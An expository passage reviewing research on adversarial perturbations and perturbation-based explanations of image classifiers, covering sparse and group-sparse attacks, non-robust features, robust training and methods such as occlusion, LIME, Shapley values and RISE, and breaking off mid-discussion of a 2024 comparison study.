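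On 4,000 ImageNet photographs, SparseFool changed the decisions of four networks every time. It altered 0.21% of the pixels on average, or about 100 in a 224 by 224 photograph. Random changes to a similar number of values succeeded on 10% to 18% of the photographs, so the choice of pixels matters.

These are not the smallest possible sets, though. On CIFAR-10, SparseFool typically changed 11 to 13 of the 1,024 pixels, while a much slower trial-and-error search needed about two. Later methods also differ in how many pixels they change. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) compared several on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For a ResNet152, the paper's new method altered 98 pixels on average and an older one, PGD-l0, altered 393. For a small vision transformer, the new method altered 211 and the older one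 170. Both methods always changed the decision. So even for a fixed classifier and norm, whether a pixel appears in the explanation can depend on the search algorithm.

### On the head, but different in each network

Modas and colleagues found that in ImageNet photographs of animals, the changed pixels tended to cluster around the head, although no particular part such as the eyes or nose stood out, and they often spread to other parts of the image too. In the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, the changes often fell on the face. Other changes resembled features of the new class. When the label changed from "bird" to "plane", the altered pixels seemed to trace wings or a tail, and when it changed to "deer", they looked a little like antlers.

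This is suggestive, but it comes from looking at examples. The researchers did not count how often the changes fell on the head or compare that rate with chance. Heads are often near the centre of a photograph and contain strong edges, so the changes might cluster there somewhat for reasons that have little to do with recognising animals.

The pattern also varied between networks. On the same photograph of a Chihuahua, the changes for three networks all fell around the important areas but were concentrated in different places. Modas and colleagues then tested whether changes made for one network would also alter another's decisions. If so, the two networks presumably depend on something in common. The table shows how often each network's decision changed, with the random changes for comparison.

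| Network tested | Changes made for VGG16 | Changes made for ResNet101 | Changes made for DenseNet161 | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100% | 25.3% | 28.2% | 18.2% |
| ResNet101 | 10.8% | 100% | 17.5% | 13.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 8.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 14.5% |

Modas and colleagues conclude that the networks share some semantic information but that the changes depend mostly on the network. The evidence seems to support the second claim much better than the first. In three of the six pairings, changes made for another network did worse than random ones. The comparison is rough because the random changes always pushed values to the extremes, which may make them unusually disruptive. Still, it gives little reason to think that these pixels would matter to image classifiers in general.

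In a later thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) suggests that dense changes transfer better between networks because they exploit directions that more networks share, whereas sparse changes match human intuition more closely but are more specific to one network. Anyone who wants explanations that are both recognisable and general would then face a trade-off. But Modas offers this contrast as an interpretation ("one could say") and does not measure the two kinds of change side by side.

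Xu and colleagues did compare transfer, and their results suggest the opposite. They altered images to make one network, Inception v3, predict a chosen wrong class, then counted how often that class appeared among the top five predictions of six other networks. Their sparser changes succeeded 25% to 28% of the time, compared with 15% to 27% for two dense methods. But even this sparser method altered about a fifth of all colour values on average in their main ImageNet experiment, roughly a hundred times the share of pixels that SparseFool altered. These studies therefore leave it unclear whether dense changes transfer better than truly sparse ones.

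There is better evidence that sparse and dense changes exploit different features. Modas trained a network on CIFAR-10 to resist dense l-infinity changes and then ran SparseFool on it. SparseFool still succeeded every time, and the share of pixels it had to change rose only from 1.27% to 2.44%.

### Changing connected patches

The method of Xu and colleagues encourages changes to fall in connected patches, a property known as group sparsity. A window moves across the image and divides it into groups of neighbouring pixels, such as squares of 13 by 13. The search then adds a penalty for the change δ_G within each group G:

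g(δ) = Σ_G ‖δ_G‖₂.

The penalty takes the l2 norm of the changes within each group and sums these norms across groups. If the search changes nine values by 1 each, the penalty is √9 = 3 when all nine are in the same group and 9 when they are in nine separate groups. Starting on a new patch therefore adds more to the penalty than changing more of a patch already in use. In one example, changing a few patches on a goose's head was enough to change the label to "sorrel", a kind of horse.

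Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, explain why patches might fall on objects more often than single pixels do. A pixel-wise search can pick any pixel with a large effect, including one in the background, while a group-wise search picks the patches with the largest combined effect. Suppose a background pixel has an effect of 5 and the pixels around it have none, while each of the nine pixels in a patch on the object has an effect of 2. The pixel-wise search picks the background pixel first, but the group-wise search picks the patch on the object because its total effect is 18.

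The reasoning is plausible if the classifier is sensitive to many neighbouring pixels on the object. If it relied on a large stretch of grass, group sparsity would favour the grass. Zhu and colleagues support their explanation with six photographs, in five of which the patches covered the most distinctive parts of the object. The exception was a picture of a killer whale, where the researchers suspect the network had learned to associate the whale with its trainer. Group sparsity may also make a network's sensitivity to single pixels harder to see, because the search avoids changing them in isolation even when they have the largest effect.

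The 2025 framework of Heshmati and colleagues, called ATOS, handles single colour values, whole pixels and patches with one formula. For each group it adds

1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖₂² / 2σ²),

which is 0 if the group is unchanged and close to 1 if the change is large compared with σ. The algorithm starts with a large σ, which makes the search smooth, and then shrinks it until the sum roughly counts the groups that have changed. For ImageNet, the patches are overlapping windows of 16 by 16 pixels, spaced two pixels apart, so the search can place a changed region almost anywhere.

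ATOS needs to change more pixels to alter the decision when it changes connected patches instead of separate pixels. The average rose from 98 pixels to 666 for the ResNet152 and from 211 to 860 for the vision transformer. A patch that looks like a clearer explanation is therefore further from the smallest set of pixels that would have altered the decision.

Heshmati and colleagues report that on ordinary networks the changed patches were only partly on the object and were not meaningful to the human eye. Even their pixel-wise changes to a picture of a chickadee followed the grid of squares into which the vision transformer divides its input, so the network's design can affect where the changed pixels appear. On robust classifiers, the patches introduced recognisable features of the new class, but for one photograph, two such classifiers switched to "snail" after visibly different changes.

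### Overlap with heatmaps, objects and human opinion

Papers on group sparsity often describe their results as explainable. *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025), for example, reports a 38.4% improvement in group-wise sparsity on ImageNet and "improved interpretability". A more compact change is easier to look at, but compactness alone doesn't mean the change falls on features humans consider relevant.

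Xu and colleagues measured interpretability by comparing their changes with class activation maps, heatmaps that use a network's internal activity to mark the regions that most support a class. They divided the l2 size of the change inside the marked region by the l2 size of the whole change. Over 500 ImageNet examples, the average was 0.77 for their method and 0.65 for the dense Carlini-Wagner changes. These scores are less impressive than they seem, because a change spread evenly over the whole image would score √0.5, or about 0.71, if the marked region covered half the image.

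A more basic problem is that a class activation map is an explanation of the network. If the network relied on a fence to recognise horses, both the map and the changes might fall on the fence, and the score would be excellent. Heshmati and colleagues compute a similar score using a map of how sensitive the class scores are to each pixel. Their search follows those same sensitivities, so some overlap is almost guaranteed.

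Boreiko and colleagues come closer to testing human relevance. They worked with a robust classifier and compared l1, l2 and an intermediate norm, l1.5, which would lower the pixels in the three-pixel example by 1.5, 0.67 and 0.17. They fixed the size of the change, rather than minimising it, and searched for the change that gave the greatest confidence in a chosen class. They then compared the altered pixels with outlines of the objects in 2,048 photographs, dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two covered. The average score was 0.05 for l1, 0.38 for l1.5 and 0.35 for l2. The l1 changes were mostly on the object but scored badly because they covered so little of it.

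They also asked 18 machine learning researchers to judge altered versions of 94 pictures. The participants thought the l1 changes introduced meaningful features of the new class in 37.5% of cases, compared with 63.1% for l1.5 and 64.0% for l2. The l1 changes did worst despite being well placed, while the l2 changes, which often spilled into the background, did about as well as the more focused l1.5 changes. Placing a change on the object does not seem to be enough to make it meaningful to people. The participants were few and all worked in the field, and they judged altered pictures rather than marking the pixels they would use to recognise the object.

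## Why small changes often miss the object

The smallest change that alters a classifier's decision about a photograph of a bird is usually faint noise spread over the whole picture, which explains little to a person. Researchers disagree about whether this noise is a side effect of how networks compute or reflects what they have learned.

### Small changes add up, and networks amplify them

One of the two causes Elliott and colleagues discuss is the number of inputs. Suppose a linear classifier gives half of the 150,528 values in a photograph a weight of +1 and the other half −1. If every value moves by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, the score rises by 0.01 × 150,528, or about 1,505. By comparison, a picture made of random values between 0 and 1 would rarely score more than a few hundred points from zero. Random noise that moves each value by 0.01 would typically change the score by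 only about 4, because most of its effects cancel out.

The change in this example is spread evenly across all the pixels, so if the bird fills a fifth of the picture, it gets a fifth of the change.

The other cause is depth. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer can enlarge a change in a particular direction. If each of 20 layers made the change 1.5 times larger, it would end up about 3,300 times larger. Engineers call this "exploding gradients" when it disrupts training. It could also explain why changing a single pixel sometimes alters a decision, which the combined effect of many tiny changes cannot explain. Elliott and colleagues argue that searches exploiting this effect tend to produce pictures unlike natural images. A well-trained classifier should respond more smoothly to changes from one natural image to another.

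If these are the only causes, the altered pixels need not have anything to do with birds.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The noise may instead alter patterns that predict the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call these patterns non-robust features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as a function g that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The label y is +1 or −1, and E is the average over the data.

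- A feature is useful if E[y·g(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so its sign tends to match the label.
- A feature is robustly useful if E[min y·g(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over all permitted small changes δ.

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but a small change to the image can stop it from doing so. Suppose every cat photograph in a collection had an invisible checkerboard pattern, 0.01 above and below the normal brightness, and every dog photograph had the reverse pattern. A classifier could identify the animal perfectly from the pattern, but changing each pixel's brightness by 0.02 would turn one pattern into the other.

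To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They picked a new class at random for each training image.
2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network choose that class.
3. They relabelled the image with the new class, so that a picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

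The new network was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a stricter version, each class always turned into the same other class. The visible dog became evidence for "cat", which should have misled the network on the test photographs, but it was still right 43.7% of the time. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random version on five medical datasets and got similar results. On pictures of tissue samples, for example, accuracy was 59.2%, against 11% for guessing.

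Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a classifier that relies on such features can be both faithful and meaningful to people. If so, much of the mismatch comes from the classifier, and a better search will not remove that part.

Later work has narrowed this claim. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. These traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random version on a reduced ImageNet. They are a less convincing explanation for the stricter version, where the visible features pointed to the wrong class. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that exploit errors in a particular classifier rather than any pattern in the data.

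Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common these "bugs" are. They checked whether a change made for one network also affected the average output of four others that differed only in their random starting values. If it did, it had presumably altered a pattern in the data. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the weakest successful changes were bugs, while most stronger ones altered patterns in the data. This is a problem for counterfactual explanations, because a search for the smallest possible change will often find a bug first.

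The bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made perturbations designed not to affect other networks. When they slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the altered images, the attacked network returned to the original label about 86% of the time, compared with under 5% for ordinary perturbations.

Even non-robust features that predict the label may be of limited use. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images containing only these features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, a network trained with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy it achieved with full images. A network that first learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, reached 7.4%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 77.5%. Li, Wang and colleagues describe non-robust features as shortcuts that work for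 one kind of training.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. A perturbation can then slightly activate many unrelated features, whose overlaps add up to a large effect on one that matters. The change looks like noise because the features it activates have little to do with one another. In small artificial networks, increasing superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and training them to resist perturbations reduced superposition. The evidence from a real network, ResNet18, is less direct because researchers cannot yet measure or control superposition in it.

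### Penalising changes inside the network

Elliott and colleagues tried to make the smallest change more informative without altering the classifier. Their search minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ_l ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖₂² + λ‖x′ − x‖₂².

- **The decision term**, (M(x′) − T)², pushes the margin M of the original class towards a target T below zero, such as −2, so that the decision changes.
- **The perceptual penalty**, Σ_l ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖₂², compares the outputs of selected layers for the altered and original images. A small change to the picture becomes costly if it grows large inside the network.
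- **The size term**, ‖x′ − x‖₂², keeps the change to the picture itself small.

The weights on the last two terms, λ′ and λ, were 10,000 and 1 in the main tests. To make a heatmap, the researchers average the squared change over each pixel's three colour values and blur the result.

The heatmaps were tested on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by drawing a box around the largest highlighted region. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box around the object was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. The table shows the share of photographs where the box was wrong, using the best threshold for each method. RISE and extremal perturbation hide parts of the picture. The guided version multiplies the penalised change by the gradient of the class score.

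| Method | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Perceptual penalty, guided | 0.41 |
| Perceptual penalty | 0.43 |
| No perceptual penalty | 0.46 |
| RISE | 0.48 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.52 |

The penalty helped, but the improvement from 0.46 to 0.43 is a difference of only about 60 photographs. The researchers also used half of the same photographs to choose which layers to penalise, which may have made their method look slightly better than it is.

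More surprisingly, the method did well even without the penalty. Individual pixels in an adversarial perturbation look like noise, but the blurred heatmap located objects better than RISE or extremal perturbation. So an invisible change can still be concentrated around the object.

The ranking depends on the test, however. When the task was only to place the heatmap's highest point on the object, extremal perturbation succeeded 88.0% of the time, RISE 86.7%, the penalised method 85.1% and the unpenalised one 81.2%. Always choosing the centre of the picture succeeded 69.6% of the time. Blurring also worsened the penalised method's score in a test that greys out the highest-ranked pixels first, from 0.07 without blur to 0.12 with the heaviest blur reported. A lower score means that the classifier's confidence fell faster.

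The penalty may make the heatmap less faithful because it rules out changes the classifier is sensitive to. The heatmap shows where the picture would have to change if changes could not grow much inside the network. But some of the remaining mistakes may reveal what the classifier relies on. For example, the method highlighted children near a tricycle and people in front of a mountain, and the classifier could be using either as part of its evidence for the class.

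The penalised changes were still invisible to people. Elliott and colleagues think this is because the penalty limits amplification but does not stop many tiny changes from adding up.

### Averaging reveals recognisable shapes

If networks share some features but differ in their noise, averaging their perturbations should make the shared part easier to see. With 270 perturbations, independent noise would shrink by a factor of √270, or about 16, while the shared part would stay the same.

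Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. For each photograph they made ten copies with different random noise and computed a perturbation for each copy on each of 270 networks. The average of each photograph's 2,700 perturbations often looked like a negative of the object, such as the outline of a shark. Adding it to the photograph reduced the contrast of the object's features.

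The researchers split the averaged perturbations into four sets of 50 and showed each set to 12 people, who chose from the 20 class names. With the highest and lowest scores in each set excluded, people named the original class correctly 80.7% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. The network VGG-16, which was not among the 270, identified the class from 56.0% of the averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of those from a single network. People were not tested on the single-network perturbations, so the study does not directly measure how much averaging helped them.

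The part of the perturbation on the object also reduced accuracy more than the part on the background, even though the background part covered a larger area. At a strength of 0.02, the object part reduced the average accuracy of four networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, depending on the method used to generate the perturbation. The background part reduced it to between 61% and 69%.

This is good evidence that ordinary networks respond to the objects people recognise. But the average shows what many networks have in common, and averaging may have removed the features that determined an individual network's answer. Averaging also worked less well for changes towards a chosen new class. Turning a hen into a cock produced a larger, redder crest, but for very different classes, such as a car and a snake, the changes differed from network to network and tended to cancel out.

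Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, found recognisable patterns in perturbations from single, non-robust networks. They searched for one perturbation that would push many images towards the same class, so the result depended less on the details of any one image. They argue that these patterns weaken the case that networks see the world very differently from people. But their method also strengthens the parts of the perturbation that strongly activate the network's deeper layers, which may favour recognisable shapes.

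*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a possible way to reconcile these findings with non-robust features. Some non-robust features may respond to small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are linked to visible features of the object. If so, these non-robust features may be less foreign to humans than a single perturbation makes them appear.

### Why robust classifiers give visible changes

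To make a classifier robust, developers usually train it on altered images. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change that most damages the current prediction, then adjusts the network to give the right answer anyway. Formally, adversarial training minimises

E[max L(x + δ, y)], where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here L measures how wrong the prediction is, and ε limits the size of the change.

An example shows why this affects explanations. Suppose a clear feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint feature averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two are independent and equally informative. The best linear classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. A typical image from the first class has feature values of 1 and 0.1, so each feature contributes 1 to a total score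 of 2.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that in this kind of model, robust training acts much like adding variance to the features. Adding 1 to both variances gives weights of 0.5 and about 0.1. The table shows the smallest l2 change that would move the typical image to the decision boundary.

| Training | Fall in clear feature | Fall in faint feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Robust | 0.98 | 0.19 |

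The ordinary classifier relies equally on both features, but the smallest change falls almost entirely on the faint one because altering the score takes less change there than in the clear one. Robust training makes the necessary change about five times larger and moves most of it to the clear feature.

Boreiko and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. With an ordinary ResNet50, their search produced high confidence in a chosen new class without adding any visible feature of that class. With robust versions of the model, it succeeded only by making meaningful changes, such as turning a cougar's coat into a cheetah's.

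Their preferred norm is l1.5, a compromise between l1 and l2. The 18 researchers who rated the pictures found the changes realistic in 38.2% of cases for l1.5, 33.8% for l2 and 23.5% for l1. They judged the changes subtle but understandable in 49.1% of cases for l1.5, 41.5% for l2 and 34.7% for l1. All the rated pictures came from one robust classifier, so the ratings do not measure how much robustness helped.

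Roberts and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Controllably Sparse Perturbations of Robust Classifiers for Explaining Predictions and Probing*, control sparsity more directly. At each step, their algorithm ranks the colour values by gradient size and changes only a top fraction of them, all by the same amount. The user can adjust this fraction, so they do not have to wait for a search that changes one value at a time.

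Roberts and Tsiligkaridis applied this method to a robust ResNet50, starting from random noise and searching for an image that the network would assign to a particular class. For "white shark", the sparse search produced a fin and a black-and-white body, while an l2 search seemed to add a diver's cage. For "jay", both produced blue colouring and striped wings. The paper also explains mistakes. The network misclassified a sidewinder snake as a horned viper, and increasing its confidence in that error made the spikes above the snake's eyes more prominent. The caption names an l2 search for these pictures, so they do not demonstrate the benefits of sparsity. The study collected no user ratings.

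### A better explanation or a different classifier?

Menn and colleagues argue that robust training mainly cleans up the gradient. By penalising large gradients, it removes noise and spreads the weight more evenly over related pixels, much as averaging does. If they are right, the robust classifier's gradient would show more clearly the features that an ordinary classifier already uses.

But robust training also changes what the classifier uses. In the study by Boreiko and colleagues, the ordinary ResNet50 classified 76.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly and the robust one 57.5%. Mouton and colleagues found that robust training reduced accuracy on pictures of tissue samples from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on versions with added noise, blur and other defects. In their example of a kidney scan, the robust network's heatmap concentrated on relevant anatomy, while the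 ordinary network's looked almost like noise. Because the two networks behave so differently, the robust network's cleaner heatmap can't simply replace the ordinary network's.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, directly observed a small artificial network losing features. Its inputs had 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Robust training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. The network reconstructed its inputs rather than classifying pictures, so the split between kept and dropped features may be much less clean in a real classifier.

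Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that robust training both removes bugs and makes networks lose non-robust features. Robustly trained networks had fewer bugs that small changes could exploit, and it took larger changes to affect patterns in the data. Removing bugs could make an explanation clearer without changing which real features the classifier uses. But when non-robust features are lost, the explanation describes a different classifier. The accuracy figures suggest that this loss is substantial.

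An explanation from a robust classifier can still suggest what to test in an ordinary one. When Boreiko and colleagues altered pictures to make their robust network classify them as "granny smith", a kind of apple, the results often contained something like text. The cause seems to have been a stock photo agency's watermark, which appeared on 53 of about 1,300 training images for that class. When the researchers added the watermark to test images, the share of "granny smith" predictions that were correct fell from 61.1% to 43.8% for the robust network, and from 90.3% to 53.2% for the ordinary ResNet50. The explanation came from the robust network, so this test was needed to show that the ordinary one used the same shortcut.

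Newer methods try to explain ordinary classifiers without using a robust one. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a heatmap to choose the region to edit, discards part of the adversarial gradient and uses an image generator to make the result realistic. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes a method for reducing changes to features that are only incidentally associated with the class.

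Using an image generator does not always solve the original problem. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compared several methods on pictures of faces. Two that use image generators, DiME and ACE, altered most decisions through faint, low-contrast changes. SCE changed decisions reliably but often added masks and textures that did not look like a real face. Even a realistic edit can mislead, because a generator may add a feature, such as a beak, along with the change that affected the classifier. To find out whether the beak mattered, one would have to add or remove it separately.

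## Covering regions and measuring the drop in score

Covering whole regions and measuring the drop in score usually produces heatmaps that look like objects, whereas the smallest change that alters a decision often looks like noise. The resemblance to objects comes partly from the classifier and partly from the shapes each method can cover.

### Four ways to score a region

The grey square that moved across the dog photograph was an example of sliding occlusion. This method scores a patch P by the drop that covering it causes:

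R(P) = f(x) − f(x with P covered).

The human-like assumption in this method is the patch size. A patch much smaller than the object may barely lower the score because the classifier can still use the rest of the object, while a large patch may cover parts of both the object and the background. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) also notes that a square patch introduces bias.

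Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaced squares with superpixels, which are connected segments of similar pixels. Their method, LIME, works as follows:

1. Divide the image into segments, 50 in a common setup.
2. Make many copies of the image, often 1,000, with a random selection of segments greyed out in each.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which segments are visible.

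Let z_j be 1 if segment j is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fit chooses a constant b and weights w_j that minimise

Σ_z π(z) [f(z) − b − Σ_j w_j z_j]², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

D is the distance between a copy and the original, so copies that resemble the original count for more. The weight w_j is the relevance of segment j.

LIME assumes that evidence follows the borders of the segments. According to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), it finds the segments by default with the Quick-Shift algorithm. Quick-Shift groups similar pixels without running the classifier, so the borders tend to fall where a person would also see them. *LIMEcraft* (2021) warns that noise in the image can change the segments and so the areas LIME marks as relevant. Its method lets users draw the segments by hand, so that a person explicitly decides where the borders go.

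Shapley values can use the same segments but divide the credit differently. For n segments, the value of segment j is

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S)],

where S runs over every set of segments that leaves out j, and f(S) is the score when only S is visible. In other words, one uncovers the segments in a random order, notes how much the score rises when j appears, and averages over all orders. The values always add up to the difference between the scores of the full image and the fully covered one.

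Fifty segments have about 10¹⁵ combinations of visible and hidden segments, so programs sample some of them. One version, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's linear fit but gives a copy with k of its n segments visible the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments from n. Copies with almost all or almost none of their segments visible get the most weight.

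Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, did without segments. RISE multiplies the image by random masks M and gives each pixel u the average score over masks that leave it visible:

R(u) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M(u) = 1].

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. In practice, RISE weights each mask by the score it produced, adds up the weighted masks, and divides each pixel's total by how often that pixel was visible.

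To make a mask, RISE randomly switches each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off, enlarges the grid smoothly to image size and shifts it by a random distance. Petsiuk and colleagues chose not to mask pixels independently because doing so could produce adversarial effects. It would also require far more samples, since a 224 by 224 image has 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible pixel masks and the grid has only 2⁴⁹. RISE therefore relies on the human-like assumption that relevance varies smoothly over areas about the size of a grid cell.

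### The same classifier, scored in four ways

Suppose a photograph of a horse has three segments: the head, the legs and the grass. The classifier's score for "horse" depends on which ones are visible.

| Visible segments | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Grass | 0.1 |
| Head | 0.8 |
| Legs | 0.8 |
| Head and legs | 0.8 |
| Head and grass | 0.9 |
| Legs and grass | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.9 |

The head and the legs are interchangeable, and the grass always adds 0.1. If we ignore the smooth edges of RISE's masks and give each of the eight combinations the same probability, the four combinations in which the head is visible score 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, an average of 0.85. The legs have the same average. The four combinations in which the grass is visible score 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, an average of 0.70.

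If LIME weights all eight combinations equally, each weight w_j is the average score with the segment visible minus the average with it covered. For the head, this is 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40.

| Method | Head | Legs | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one segment at a time | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Shapley values | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| RISE | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

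Occlusion marks only the grass, because covering either the head or the legs leaves the other visible. A reader might conclude that this classifier recognises horses by the grass, although the grass contributes the least. The other methods avoid this error because they cover several segments at once.

LIME can still make the same error if it gives much more weight to copies close to the original. In the extreme case, only the full image and the copies with one segment covered would count, and LIME's weights for the three segments would be 0, 0 and 0.10, as with occlusion. RISE gives the grass 0.70, but a segment with no effect would get 0.65, the average score over all eight combinations, so only differences between RISE scores are informative.

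### Searching for the best mask

Instead of averaging over random masks, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the best one. Their mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible), and x_m is the image with the hidden parts replaced, usually by blur. The "deletion game" hides as little as possible while lowering the score, and the "preservation game" keeps as little as possible while maintaining it:

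- **Deletion**: minimise λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(x_m).
- **Preservation**: minimise λ‖m‖₁ − f(x_m).

The number λ sets the penalty on area. In the horse example, with a suitable λ, preservation would keep only the head or only the legs, whichever is smaller, while deletion would hide both.

With no further restrictions, the search behaved much like an adversarial attack. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. Another created sharp shapes in the sky instead of hiding the pole in the picture. Fong and Vedaldi therefore used a 28 by 28 mask, enlarged it eightfold and blurred it. They also shifted the image at random by a few pixels during the search and penalised differences between neighbouring mask values. The full objective is

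λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ_u ‖∇m(u)‖^β + E_τ[f(x_m after a shift of τ)].

Here ∇m(u) measures how quickly the mask changes at pixel u, and β controls how heavily the penalty falls on abrupt changes.

The search begins with the smallest circle at the centre of the image that removes 99% of the score when blurred. This also assumes that the subject is near the centre, where photographers often put it. Fong and Vedaldi found that eyes were more relevant than feet on average in all 76 animal classes they examined. Starting at the centre may have contributed to this, since feet are often nearer the edge of a photograph.

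It is also hard to choose λ₁ and λ₂, because area, smoothness and score have no common unit. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area instead. For a share a of the image, they find the mask

m_a = argmax f(x_m), where ‖m‖₁ = a · (number of pixels) and m is smooth.

The algorithm enforces the area by sorting the mask values and penalising any difference from a list with the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. It enforces smoothness by expanding every point of a coarser mask into a soft-edged disc. The researchers tried areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and chose the smallest at which the masked image scored at least as high as the full image. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it.

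Fong and colleagues call such a mask "extremal" because no smaller mask does as well. This holds only among smooth masks, and only if the search found the best one. The scattered pixel sets that Carter and colleagues found are not smooth masks, so a much smaller set of pixels may also preserve the score.

### How one pixel can look like an object

Imagine a classifier that returns "dog" whenever one particular pixel is visible, and suppose this pixel lies on the dog's ear. A perfectly precise heatmap would show a single dot, but none of these methods would produce one:

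- **Occlusion** with a 64 by 64 patch records the full drop at every position where the patch covers the pixel. The centres of these patches fill a 64 by 64 square, about 8% of a 224 by 224 image.
- **LIME** and **Shapley values** mark the whole segment that contains the pixel, perhaps the entire ear.
- **RISE** produces a soft blob several dozen pixels wide, because each grid cell covers 32 by 32 pixels before smoothing.
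- **Extremal perturbations** keep at least 5% of the image, or about 2,500 pixels.

A person would probably take any of these heatmaps as evidence that the classifier recognises ears. The heatmaps highlight the right location, but the outline of the ear comes from the segmentation. If the pixel were in the background, the heatmaps would highlight a piece of background, so these methods do not always highlight the object.

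Covering a region also measures only the combined effect of everything inside it. If one half of a patch raises the score by 0.3 and the other half lowers it by 0.3, covering the whole patch may not change the score. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no choice of visible segments can explain why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", because the evidence is spread over the whole image. Fong and Vedaldi report that their method produced no useful heatmaps for very small objects, and attribute this to its penalties on area and roughness.

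These methods can still reveal large enough surprises in what a classifier relies on. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask highlighted the spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and covering each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. They suspect that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of sheep, RISE showed that ResNet50's score for "cow" came from a black sheep.

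Fong and Vedaldi justify smooth masks by arguing that ordinary images almost never contain the patterns an unrestricted search exploits. Ruling these patterns out makes sense if the aim is to explain the classifier's normal behaviour. But a smooth mask cannot separate the visible object from the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in ordinary photographs. A heatmap that looks like an object is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier uses the features people see there.

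### Which part of RISE makes it work?

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with other methods on ImageNet. They used the deletion test described earlier, which removes the most relevant pixels first. They also used an insertion test, which restores pixels to a blurred image in the same order and should make the score rise quickly. The results here are for ResNet50, and each is the average height of the score curve.

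| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

The methods differ in several ways, so the table cannot show why RISE did best. RISE used 8,000 masked copies of each image and LIME used 1,000. They also used different regions and different formulas for turning scores into relevance.

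Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, separated these choices by testing more than 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They covered each image in ten steps, once starting with the least relevant pixels and once with the most relevant, and averaged the scores for each order. Their measure is the first average minus the second, and a higher result is better.

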